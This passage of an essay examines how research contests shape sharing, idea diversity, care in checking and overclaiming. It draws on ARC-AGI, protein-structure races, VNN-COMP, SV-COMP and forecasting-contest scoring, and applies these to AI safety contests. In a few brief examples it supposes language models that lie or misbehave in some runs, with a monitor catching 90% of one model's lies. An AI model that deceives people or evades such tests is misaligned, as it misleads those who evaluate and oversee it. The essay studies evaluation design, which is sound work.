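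Yet scores rose sharply. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the Duck scored 1.21 on the hidden games in June. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the final ranking with 72.56%, so publishing its program did not keep the team from winning. Sharing doesn't explain the whole rise, because entrants also moved to better language models during the contest. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that disclosure held the contest back.

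Tufa Labs had found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play, but another competitor, Banwait, still wrote a program that measures the shapes and connections on the game board and describes them to the model. Banwait scored 16.53 on the hidden games, nearly fourteen times the Duck's score in June, although with a newer model. If every entrant had accepted Tufa Labs' finding, nobody would have tested this approach.

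Publishing code also lets others combine approaches that fail on different problems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver for the ARC-AGI-2 track that contains no neural network. It solved 13% of a public set of puzzles. They then combined it with the winner of the 2025 contest, a neural system that had scored 24% on the private set, and reached 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. The three figures come from different sets of puzzles, so they do not show exactly how much each part contributed. Case and Danger could combine the two systems only because the 2025 winner's code was public, and that winner had been built on the winning entry from 2024.

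Publishing at the end of each contest gives later entrants these benefits without drawing current entrants to the leader's approach. Within a contest, an organiser could instead pay for reports of failures, as Delaney proposes. In the two-approach example, if one entrant tries A first and reports any failure, the other can then turn to B, and the chance of a solution is 40.5%, the same as if they had split from the start.

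### When entrants use the same AI

AI assistance can make entries alike even when the entrants have no contact. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) compared ideas from people who used ChatGPT with ideas from people who did not. In a task to invent a toy made from a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the other group's. Nine participants in the ChatGPT group independently gave their toy the same name.

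Research ideas may repeat in the same way. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 short research proposals on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. If a contest received those proposals, its judges would have to read about 20 for every distinct idea. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The cause may persist, though, because entrants who give similar instructions to the same system draw from the same distribution of answers.

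Using different models may reduce duplication less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Entrants across the field could therefore make the same errors if they rely on models to judge whether an argument is sound.

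Contest rules can narrow the choice further. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 track had no internet access during scoring, so they needed a freely available model that could run on the contest's hardware. Frieder (2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*) and Banwait both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Entrants who use the same model may not have the same failures, because much depends on the software around it. Banwait gave another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a simple maze as a table of numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 moves. It needed 12 to 24 moves when it received a picture, and 6 when it could also use a description of the layout and write code to search for a path. Banwait ran each version only once, but the differences are large. Two teams that presented the maze differently would have had very different results from the same model. Frieder similarly attributes a top-ranked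 entry's success to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

An organiser who expects heavy use of AI could generate a few hundred entries with popular models before the contest opens, publish them, and refuse to award prizes to entries that merely repeat them. This would cost a few dollars an attempt, far less than judging the same idea two hundred times, and would show entrants which ideas their rivals are likely to get from AI.

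## Care: how rivalry changes the time spent checking

A funder can rely only on entries that are correct. Care can mean rerunning an experiment, rereading code or looking for flaws in an argument one would like to believe. This checking takes time away from producing new results, which judges can see more easily. A week spent confirming existing experiments may leave an entry looking the same, while an extra experiment adds a page.

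A contest can therefore increase researchers' total effort while reducing the time they spend checking. A researcher who normally works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them checking might work 55 hours a week during a contest but spend only 5 checking. In an interview for *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), an astronomer said that a paper can look high-quality even when its author knows they treated one data point inconsistently.

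Competition for jobs in science may also reduce the time researchers spend checking. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) describes a well-known model in which researchers who take time to check their work publish less, lose jobs to faster colleagues and become rarer. According to the paper, researchers can also publish more by collaborating more, without lowering the quality of their work. In a contest, a larger team can have one member check results while another produces them.

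### Checking during a race

Suppose an entrant has a draft result with a 40% chance of containing a fatal error, and each week of checking halves that chance. Each week, there is also a 20% chance that a rival wins and ends the contest. Only a correct entry earns the prize.

| Weeks of checking | Chance of error | Chance that no rival has won | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |
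| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 0.576 |
| 3 | 5% | 51% | 0.486 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 41% | 0.399 |

The entrant does best to submit after one week, with a 20% chance of error. If the deadline were fixed four weeks away and submitting early gave no advantage, the entrant could use all four weeks to check and reduce the chance of error to 2.5%. With a second rival as fast as the first, a week of checking would lower the entrant's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.51, so the entrant would submit the unchecked draft.

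If judges cannot detect errors, the entrant is certain to win by submitting at once but has only an 80% chance after waiting a week to check. The entrant therefore submits at once, with a 40% chance of error. In this example, judges would have to catch more than five in six errors to make even one week of checking worthwhile. A deadline alone would not help, because the entrant would have time to check but would earn more by using that time to make the entry look impressive.

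A contest can also create a race by paying less for later submissions, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. If the value of a correct entry fell steadily to half over the four weeks, the entrant in the example would again stop checking after one week.

### Races to solve protein structures

The best field evidence on care comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals, and adjust a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the data. Spending more time on the crystals or the model usually gives a better structure.

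Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 structures that were each the first of their kind in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They measured quality by the level of detail in the data, the share of implausible bond angles, and how well the model fit data the scientist had set aside while building it. The archive calculates or validates these measures, so authors can't inflate them.

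They also estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts available beforehand, such as the protein's species and how many papers already discussed it. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

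When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, those on important proteins were still about 0.5 standard deviations worse, which suggests the difference isn't only due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. They also controlled for protein size, since important proteins might be harder to solve, but this reduced the original difference by only about a tenth.

As a further check, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, which aimed to map a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Only 19% of these groups' structures led to a paper, compared with 83% of other scientists' structures. On low-potential proteins, both groups did work of similar quality. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more among the other scientists than among the structural genomics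 groups. Hill and Stein prefer this smaller estimate of the effect of competition, which assumes that any hidden difficulty of important proteins affects both groups equally.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those who imagined having no rival expected to take 17. An index of the checks they planned to make was only 3.4% lower with a rival. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or they may have expected to save time in other ways. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that rivalry makes researchers hurry than that it makes them less careful. A larger version, with 8,237 responses from several sciences, found that rivalry shortened expected timetables in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

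Later work repaired about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those that brought no improvement, so the lower end seems more credible.

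A safety test built on contaminated data would have a similar problem, because better analysis couldn't repair it. Other mistakes are easier to fix. If a test suite has too few questions, its designers can add more and still use the existing ones.

### A guessing game with a rival

A poor protein structure can still be correct, so the archive data do not directly show whether rivalry leads people to wrong answers. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested this with 260 Arizona State University students. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles that hid either yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could uncover one tile a second before guessing. A student who had seen six yellow tiles and one blue, for example, could be 88% sure that yellow was the majority.

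Students without a rival gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Those with a rival played against the recorded performance of an earlier student. If the rival had already guessed correctly, a student who guessed later neither gained nor lost points.

Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. They took less care even though a wrong guess could lose them as much as a right one earned.

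In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could beat their rival by working faster. Those with a rival again uncovered fewer tiles (3.1 fewer) and were again 7 points less accurate, but they did not solve the problems noticeably faster. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early may have been an easier way to compete than doing arithmetic faster, although earlier experiments found that competition increases effort on similar tasks.

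The game leaves out many ways researchers can respond to a rival, such as choosing a less crowded question or dropping a project. Each grid was also independent of the others, and people might take more care if one mistake could spoil their later work, as when a team builds several experiments on the same code. The rivals were recordings of students who had faced no competition, so the experiment could not show whether two competitors would drive each other to guess earlier and earlier.

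### When others copy the winners

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) used a computer simulation to study the long-run effects of rivalry. Simulated scientists chose how much data to collect for each study. Larger studies were more reliable but took longer, which gave rivals more time to publish first. Later generations tended to copy the most successful scientists. Over time, rewards for being first led the scientists to run small, unreliable studies, and fiercer competition strengthened the effect.

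In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin recalls a reviewer calling the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair for the basic finding, since the simulation assumes that care takes time and delay is risky. The simulation is more useful for comparing reforms.

Scoop protection, a reform under which a journal accepts a finding even if someone else has just published the same one, led to larger studies in the simulation. Adding a fixed setup time to each study, such as by requiring scientists to register the plan in advance, had the same effect. Suppose a small study needs one week of data collection and a large one needs four. In 20 weeks, a scientist can complete 20 small studies or 5 large ones. If every study also needs four weeks of preparation, the scientist can complete only 4 small studies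 or 2.5 large ones, so small studies lose most of their advantage.

Rewarding negative results made research worse in the simulation, because a small study often finds no effect even when one exists. The same could happen in a safety contest. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has a 60% chance of showing no misbehaviour, while a test of 500 runs has less than a 1% chance. A prize for reporting that a model passed would therefore favour weaker tests. An organiser who wants reports of failed approaches and null results should ask entrants to show that their test was large enough to find the effect they sought.

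### The value of a fast result

Rivalry also has benefits. Scientists surveyed for *The culture of scientific research* believed that competition for jobs and funding brings out the best in people but also encourages poor practices. Of those who commented on competition's effects, 29% raised problems such as rushing, cutting corners and using less rigorous methods. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) found that competing groups may check one another's results, which makes the findings more robust. A contest gains this benefit only if entrants can see each other's work and have a reason to examine it.

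The COVID-19 pandemic showed both the benefits and the harms of speed. According to Hill and Stein, rapid publication of the structure of the virus's spike protein was key to developing vaccines. But AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people in its vaccine trial half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure, and the mistake made scientists less confident in the results.

Delaying a safeguard for an AI system already in use leaves the system unprotected for longer. Suppose a working safeguard is worth one unit for each week between its release and the system's retirement, while a faulty one is worth nothing. If the system will retire T weeks after the draft is ready, releasing the safeguard after one week of checking is worth 0.8(T − 1) on average, and releasing it after four weeks is worth 0.975(T − 4). The longer check is better if T is more than about 18 weeks. If a faulty safeguard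 does as much harm each week as a working one does good, perhaps because the developer drops other precautions, the longer check is better from about 9 weeks. Rushing therefore makes most sense when developers will soon replace the system or when a faulty result does little harm.

Scientists can sometimes release results early without a race. On average, the structural genomics groups deposited their structures 0.6 years after collecting the data, while other scientists took 1.7 years. The genomics groups' proteins were somewhat simpler, but the groups seem to have been faster mainly because they usually did not wait to write a paper. A safety funder could ask entrants to share an urgent result as a short note marked "unchecked" and postpone the prize decision until the entrants have had time to examine it.

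### From biology to safety contests

Hill and Stein say their results should apply elsewhere if researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by finishing second, and can improve quality through steady work.

A safety contest often meets the first condition by naming a problem and attaching a large prize to it. If it pays only the first success, it meets the second condition more fully than structural biology does. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a companion study, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations, so they kept most of the credit. In the example, the entrant would do best to check for four weeks instead of one if the runner-up kept 79% of the prize. Contests that pay the runner-up nothing could therefore reduce care more than the biology data suggest.

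Whether the third condition holds depends on the kind of research. More time makes it easier to rerun a safety test, inspect the data for contamination or find a bug. It may help less with a conceptual argument, because an author who has overlooked a possibility may still miss it after another month of rereading.

Evidence suggests that AI researchers could take much more care. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers and found an average of 4.66 per paper. At the NeurIPS conference, 30.8% of papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake, and the share rose over time. The study did not test whether competition was the cause.

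AI could make checking faster. If it let the entrant in the example halve the chance of error in a day instead of a week, while rivals kept their old pace, the entrant would check for three days and submit with a 5% chance of error. If AI also sped up the rivals by the same factor, the entrant would still submit with a 20% chance of error, but six days sooner.

### Deadlines, shared credit and marks for checking

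For most safety contests, a fixed deadline seems better than paying the first entrant to succeed. It removes the reward for haste and lets judges compare all the entries. Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues argue in *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field* that a race may still be more efficient because it can prevent excess participation. That advantage is greatest when a program can confirm a success at once, since the other teams can then stop work without much risk that the winning entry is wrong.

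Removing deadlines is not enough to ensure care. *To Err Is Human* found more mistakes per paper in TMLR, a journal that accepts papers all year, than in NeurIPS or ICLR, which are conferences with submission deadlines. The papers may differ in length and subject, so this does not show that deadlines help. A contest deadline does not guarantee care either, because entrants may also be racing to publish outside the contest. An organiser can reduce that pressure by recording when each team submits and keeping entries confidential until the deadline, so that nobody loses credit by waiting.

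**Credit for near-simultaneous results.** An organiser who has to run a race can pay runners-up who finish soon after the winner. In the example, suppose a correct entry earns half the prize if it arrives up to two weeks after a rival's winning entry. The entrant then does best to check for two weeks instead of one, which halves the chance of error to 10%. The funder may pay one and a half prizes, but it gets a second result to compare with the first. The funder must keep the winning entry secret for those two weeks, or others could copy it.

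Structural biologists once had a stronger rule. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the structure without competing. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Hill and Stein argue that such a rule works well when most of the uncertainty comes early and later work is fairly predictable. It would work poorly in a safety contest when a second team might succeed with a different method or catch the first team's mistake.

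Competition can increase care when judges look for evidence of it. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reports that acceptance rates at the top five economics journals fell from about 15% in the 1970s to 6% in the early 2010s. Researchers responded to rising standards by adding more and more robustness checks, which test whether a result survives changes to the analysis. A contest could similarly base part of its score on evidence of checking.

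In a race where judges cannot detect errors, waiting a week reduces the chance of winning by a fifth, so the bonus for a documented week of checking would have to exceed a quarter of the prize. With a fixed deadline, a much smaller bonus could be enough.

Entrants may produce checks for show. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who cannot observe researchers' quality and demands broader studies as a sign of it. In the model, as research becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can better imitate stronger ones, and the amount of verified knowledge can fall. Awarding marks for the number of checks would have the same weakness, since an AI system can generate dozens of extra analyses that are unlikely to reveal a problem. An organiser would do better to reward a few checks that could have overturned the main result. Entrants could state each check before running it, along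 with the outcome that would count against their result, and then report the errors they found and corrected.

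## Overclaiming: what happens when false claims cost points

An organiser who cannot watch entrants check their work can still deduct points for the errors that remain. These penalties apply only to false claims, but a claim can go beyond its evidence and still turn out to be true. Let q be a reasonable reader's confidence in a claim after reading the report, and p the same reader's confidence after examining everything the entrant had, including the code and the failed runs. The report overclaims when q is clearly higher than p.

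Only some honest errors are overclaims under this definition. If a bug in a team's code inflates a safeguard's measured success rate to 98% and the team reports that figure, it has overclaimed, even though nobody meant to mislead. A team that runs a sound test, draws an unlucky sample and reports the proper margin of error has not overclaimed, even if the true rate lies outside that margin.

A true result can also be described too broadly. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one model's lies. The paper's title would overclaim by describing the monitor as a lie detector for language models in general, even if other teams later found that it worked on every model they tried.

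Reporting only a method's best run misleads readers even if the number is accurate. If a method averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 3 between runs, the best of 20 runs will score about 75.6 on average. An entrant who presents 75.6 as the method's score overclaims unless they also state that it is the best of 20 runs and that the average is 70.

Omitted failures are the hardest to judge, because every sentence in the report may be true. Suppose a safeguard works on four models and fails on a fifth, but the report leaves out the failure. The judge can ask whether knowing about it would lower a reader's confidence in the report's conclusion. The failure would hardly affect a claim that the safeguard can work, but it would greatly weaken a recommendation that developers rely on it.

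### A disagreement over valid counterexamples

Deciding which claims are false can be hard even in a contest about mathematical proof. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs that try to prove properties of neural networks, for instance that an image classifier gives the same answer however the pixels vary within a small range. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as an objective comparison of how well the methods scale and how fast they run. A program can report that the property holds, report that the network violates it, or give no answer. To show a violation, it must supply a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the property.

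In November 2025, four months after the organisers had presented that year's results, Wu told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025) that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because the machines round numbers slightly differently. Each report of such a counterexample was true on the machine that produced it but too broad as a claim about the network.

The organisers responded by scoring the contest twice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how they based the ranking on counterexamples that worked on their own machines, then recalculated it with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, fifth and sixth place swapped. One program, SobolBox, also dropped from 1,122 proved properties to 740, presumably because the organisers now accepted counterexamples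 to the rest. The organisers left the choice of rule for later contests to discussion.

The organisers also had to decide for themselves how to treat counterexample files that gave the wrong output for the network, or none. They ignored the stated outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, so a report with a false detail counted as correct if its main claim held. A research contest faces the same choice, and should tell entrants in advance which statements in an entry can lose them points if false.

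### The confidence a penalty demands

Suppose a true claim earns a points, a false one loses b, and silence earns nothing. An entrant with confidence p expects pa − (1 − p)b from making the claim. This is positive only if

p > b/(a + b).

In 2025, VNN-COMP gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so answering raised a program's score on average only if the answer had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests programs that look for software faults such as memory errors, also deducts points for wrong answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the scores SV-COMP has used since 2021.

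| Contest and answer | Correct | Wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2025, either answer | +10 | −150 | 93.75% |
| SV-COMP 2026, "the program has the property" | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP 2026, "the program violates it" | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |

The formula has the same form as the funder's rule for acting on an assurance. If the ratio of the penalty to the reward equals the ratio of the harm from a false assurance to the benefit from a true one, entrants will give an assurance only when the funder would want to act on it.

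A penalty also gives entrants a reason to check their claims. Suppose a check is certain to reveal whether a claim is false. Without it, an entrant whose confidence p is above the threshold would make the claim and risk the penalty, so checking raises the expected score by (1 − p)b. An entrant below the threshold would stay silent, so checking raises the expected score by pa. Under VNN-COMP's scores, the gain is 4.5 points for an entrant who is 97% confident and 6 points for one who is 60% confident. With no penalty, checking gains nothing, because a false claim scores the same as silence.

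All of this assumes that somebody catches every false claim. If judges catch only a fraction d and award points for the rest as though they were true, the threshold falls to 1 − a/(d(a + b)). With VNN-COMP's scores, it would be 87.5% if judges caught half of all false claims and 37.5% if they caught a tenth. To restore the original threshold when judges catch only a tenth, the organiser would have to raise the penalty from 150 points to 1,590. Few people would risk losing that many points over an honest mistake, so improving detection is more practical.

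### Wrong answers that remain

Heavy penalties have not eliminated wrong answers. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2025, 62 of about 13,200 answers were wrong or lacked a counterexample, all from three of the seven programs. SobolBox gave 55 of them and came last, but NeuralSAT gave five and still came second.

SobolBox was right about 96% of the time, which is above the threshold. Before the organisers weighted the benchmarks, it gained 14,390 points from correct answers and lost 8,250 from errors, so it scored higher than it would have by giving no answers. It would have scored higher still by withholding its least reliable answers, since the threshold applies to each claim and not to average accuracy.

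The best programs in SV-COMP rarely give wrong answers. On 36,402 tasks involving C programs, the overall winner, UAutomizer, gave 16,550 correct answers that earned points and 10 wrong ones. CPAchecker, in second place, gave 21,632 correct answers that earned points and 4 wrong ones. By contrast, Infer, which the organisers ran without its developers' active support, scored −131,447 in a category where the maximum was 23,331.

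These counts probably understate how often the tools would be wrong on new problems. SV-COMP's teams see their results during a training phase and can fix their tools before the final run. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before the training phase ends. In VNN-COMP, a false report that a property holds usually goes unpunished unless another program finds a counterexample. One exception is a set of 100 problems that its designer built with known answers to test the programs for bugs.

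SV-COMP also gives no points for some correct answers that lack confirmed evidence. In many categories, a tool must supply a "witness", a file of evidence that another program can check, and a correct answer scores nothing if no checker confirms its witness. In the largest category, the second-placed tool, ESBMC-kind, lost credit for 2,456 correct answers this way, a quarter of its total. This rule targets overclaiming more directly than a penalty for false answers does, because it depends on the evidence as well as on whether the answer is true. It may also deny credit for good evidence that the available checkers cannot handle.

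### When only first place pays

The formula assumes that entrants want to maximize their expected points. Entrants competing for a single prize want to win it instead, and a false claim that loses points can't take a prize from those who are already behind.

Suppose team A has finished with 1,000 points under VNN-COMP's scores and wins any tie. Team B has 960 points and can still make five claims, each with an independent 60% chance of being correct. Each claim would lose B 54 points on average, so B would make none of them if it cared only about points. But B can win the prize only if it makes all five and they are all correct, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If B tries this, the organiser should expect two of the five claims to be false.

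A second prize can restore the deterrent if a third team is close behind B. Suppose that team has 800 points. One false claim would leave B in second place with 850 points, but two would drop it to third. If the second prize is worth more than about a tenth of the first, B is better off staying silent.

VNN-COMP and SV-COMP also deter false claims by publishing the number of wrong answers next to each tool's name. A developer who wants engineers to trust a verifier has a reason to avoid errors even when they would not affect the ranking. Entrants in a one-off safety contest may have less reputation at stake, so the organiser can't rely as much on published error counts.

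### Exaggerated forecasts

Contests in forecasting have the same problem in a form that is easy to calculate. Forecasters give a probability for each event, and the organiser often uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of

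p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q = p. An honest report therefore gets the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

A prize for the best score removes the guarantee that honest forecasting is the best strategy. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically push the reported probability towards 0 or 1. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, the first of whom believes an event has an 80% chance and the second 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she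 reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0225.

Exaggeration can even keep the best forecaster from winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50% and three forecasters who report 50%, 90% and 10%. The first forecaster is exactly right but cannot win, because one of the other two will always be closer to the outcome.

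People do act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the platform Kaggle to predict the results of US college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest can have only a limited number of outcomes, whereas a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to let accuracy determine each forecaster's chance of winning. For n forecasters and one event, it works as follows:

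1. Give each forecast a score of 1 minus its Brier score, so that a perfect forecast scores 1 and the worst possible one scores 0.
2. Give every forecaster a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's own score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner at random using these chances, which always add up to 1.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Her chance of winning now rises with a proper score, so exaggerating can only lower it.

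When there are many events, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries takes the prize. Reporting honestly remains a forecaster's best strategy, whatever the others report and however much the forecaster dislikes risk. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Both results require the events to be independent and the forecasters to believe that they are. If the events are related, the organiser can pick one at random and hold a single lottery on it. This keeps forecasters honest but makes the result depend heavily on luck.

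The method's main drawback is its reliance on luck. In a field of n entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning each lottery. With 100 entrants, that is 2%, compared with 1% for an average forecaster, so it takes many events to tell the two apart. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n for the lotteries, but only log n for picking the highest score among honest forecasters. Their worst-case formulas guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best of 100 entrants after about 444,000 events with the lotteries, or about 1,500 with the highest score. A typical contest would need fewer.

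They also propose a compromise that needs about as few events as picking the highest score. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with total score, so a small change in one report can't turn a loser into a certain winner. Forecasters may still misreport slightly, but they never gain by straying far from their beliefs.

Few research contests have thousands of outcomes to score. A team may also find it hard to accept losing a draw when it had the best entry, and a sponsor may not want to announce a winner chosen partly by chance.

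### Stanford's contest to predict test results

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, run by the Stanford group AIMS, has enough data to make exaggeration much less attractive. Entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly, without running the system. AIMS draws up to 1,000 recorded answers for each submission and calculates a separate Brier score for each AI system. A program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Submissions were open from 1 September to 30 November 2026.

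Suppose an entrant believes each answer has an 80% chance of being correct but considers reporting 90%. The next table gives the probability that the exaggerated forecasts would get a better Brier score than the honest ones, assuming the belief is accurate and the answers are independent.

| Answers scored | Chance that exaggerating gives a better score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 8% |
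| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

Scoring many answers therefore gives much of the benefit of a lottery without the luck. But answers from one AI system are not independent. The entrant might give each answer an 80% chance of being correct because they think the system has a two-thirds chance of getting 90% of the questions right and a one-third chance of getting only 60% right. Reporting 90% instead of 80% then gives a better score two times in three, even with 1,000 answers. The contest reduces this uncertainty by letting a submission request some of the true results before it makes its predictions.

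Every submitting team shares authorship of the paper about the results, but only the top teams get workshop presentations and named authorship, so a team just below the cut-off still has some reason to exaggerate. AIMS reviews the top entries by hand before confirming the ranking, but a reviewer would find it hard to tell a strategic forecast from an overconfident one.

### Newcomers and cautious entrants

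An entrant needs to know how reliable their confidence is, and a newcomer may not. Under VNN-COMP's scoring, someone who feels 95% sure but is right only 85% of the time loses an average of 14 points per claim. Underconfidence also hurts, because someone who feels 90% sure but is right 97% of the time stays silent and misses out on an average of 5.2 points for each claim they withhold.

Twelve new tools entered SV-COMP in 2026 despite the penalties. This is only weak evidence that penalties don't deter newcomers, because nobody knows how many more would have entered without them. Some of the newcomers did well. JLiSA gave no wrong answers and came third among Java tools, although it solved only 617 tasks against the winner's 1,033. Another newcomer, iekke, came third in a category for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. It lost 1,408 points for 66 wrong answers, before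 the organisers weighted the subcategories, and finished 88 points behind second place. The training phase may also explain why newcomers do well. A safety contest could copy it by giving each team a practice round with private feedback and no penalties.

Penalties can also make giving no answer too attractive. Huawei paid for prizes in a small SV-COMP category of 66 tasks, where the maximum score was 123. CPAchecker won €1,500 with 3 points, and UGemCutter won €500 with 1. Deagle, which had won the main category for concurrent programs, scored −11. A tool that answered nothing would have scored 0, ahead of Deagle and one point behind UGemCutter. An organiser who sees scores like these in a trial round should lower the penalty or choose easier tasks, unless a wrong answer does sixteen times as much harm as a correct one does good.

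Stopping scores from falling below zero would spare newcomers some embarrassment, but an entrant on zero could then make wild claims for free.

### Vague claims

Entrants can avoid penalties for false claims by making claims too vague to disprove. No test could disprove "This method may improve honesty in some settings," for example. Entrants can also reduce their risk by weakening a testable claim. Suppose an entrant is 95% sure that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and 99.5% sure that it is below 10%. If each claim earns 10 points when true and loses 150 when false, the strong claim is worth 2 points on average and the weak one 9.2, so the entrant makes the weak one.

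The organiser can correct this by awarding fewer points for weaker claims. If the weak claim earned 2 points if true and lost 30 if false, it would be worth 1.84 points on average, and the entrant would choose the strong claim. An entrant who was only 94% sure of the strong claim would still choose the weak one, as the organiser would want. The organiser would have to list the claims and their values before the contest starts, which is feasible for failure rates but not for a new argument about how AI systems might behave. For such arguments, penalties would mostly lead entrants to hedge, and judges would do better to reward precise statements than to punish mistakes.

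### Paying for confidence, limits and null results

An organiser can ask entrants how confident they are in each claim instead of setting a threshold. An entrant who states 99% confidence in a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.98, while one who states 60% gets 0.36 (lower is better). The funder learns more from a claim with a stated confidence than from a bare claim, and can decide how much confidence each use requires. QANTA's *Computer Rules* (2026), for a question-answering contest, already include a measure of this kind, "calibrated accuracy", on the leaderboard next to the points for correct answers.

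Entrants should not choose the claims, because they could fill an entry with obvious truths and score almost perfectly. The organiser could instead publish a forecast for each question beforehand and pay for improvements on it. Suppose specialists give a safeguard a 70% chance of surviving a planned attack, and an entrant who has studied it says 95%. If the safeguard survives, the entrant's Brier score is 0.09 better than the specialists'. If it fails, the entrant's score is 0.41 worse. A typical entry contains only a few such claims, so a prize for the best score would encourage exaggeration, which small payments in proportion to the score would avoid.

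Entrants who admit where their method fails may lose points, because judges may think less of it. Suppose an admission loses 20 points, and the judges have a one in four chance of finding the failure on their own. Disclosure then gives the higher expected score only if the penalty for an undisclosed failure exceeds 80 points. An organiser could also award points for each stated limit that is specific enough to test. "Our results may not generalise" should earn nothing, but "the monitor misses most lies longer than 500 words" could earn as much as a positive claim if a test confirms it.

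A test that finds no failures should earn credit for what it rules out. If a model fails in none of n independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is about 6% for 50 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. Basing credit on the limit removes the advantage of small tests.

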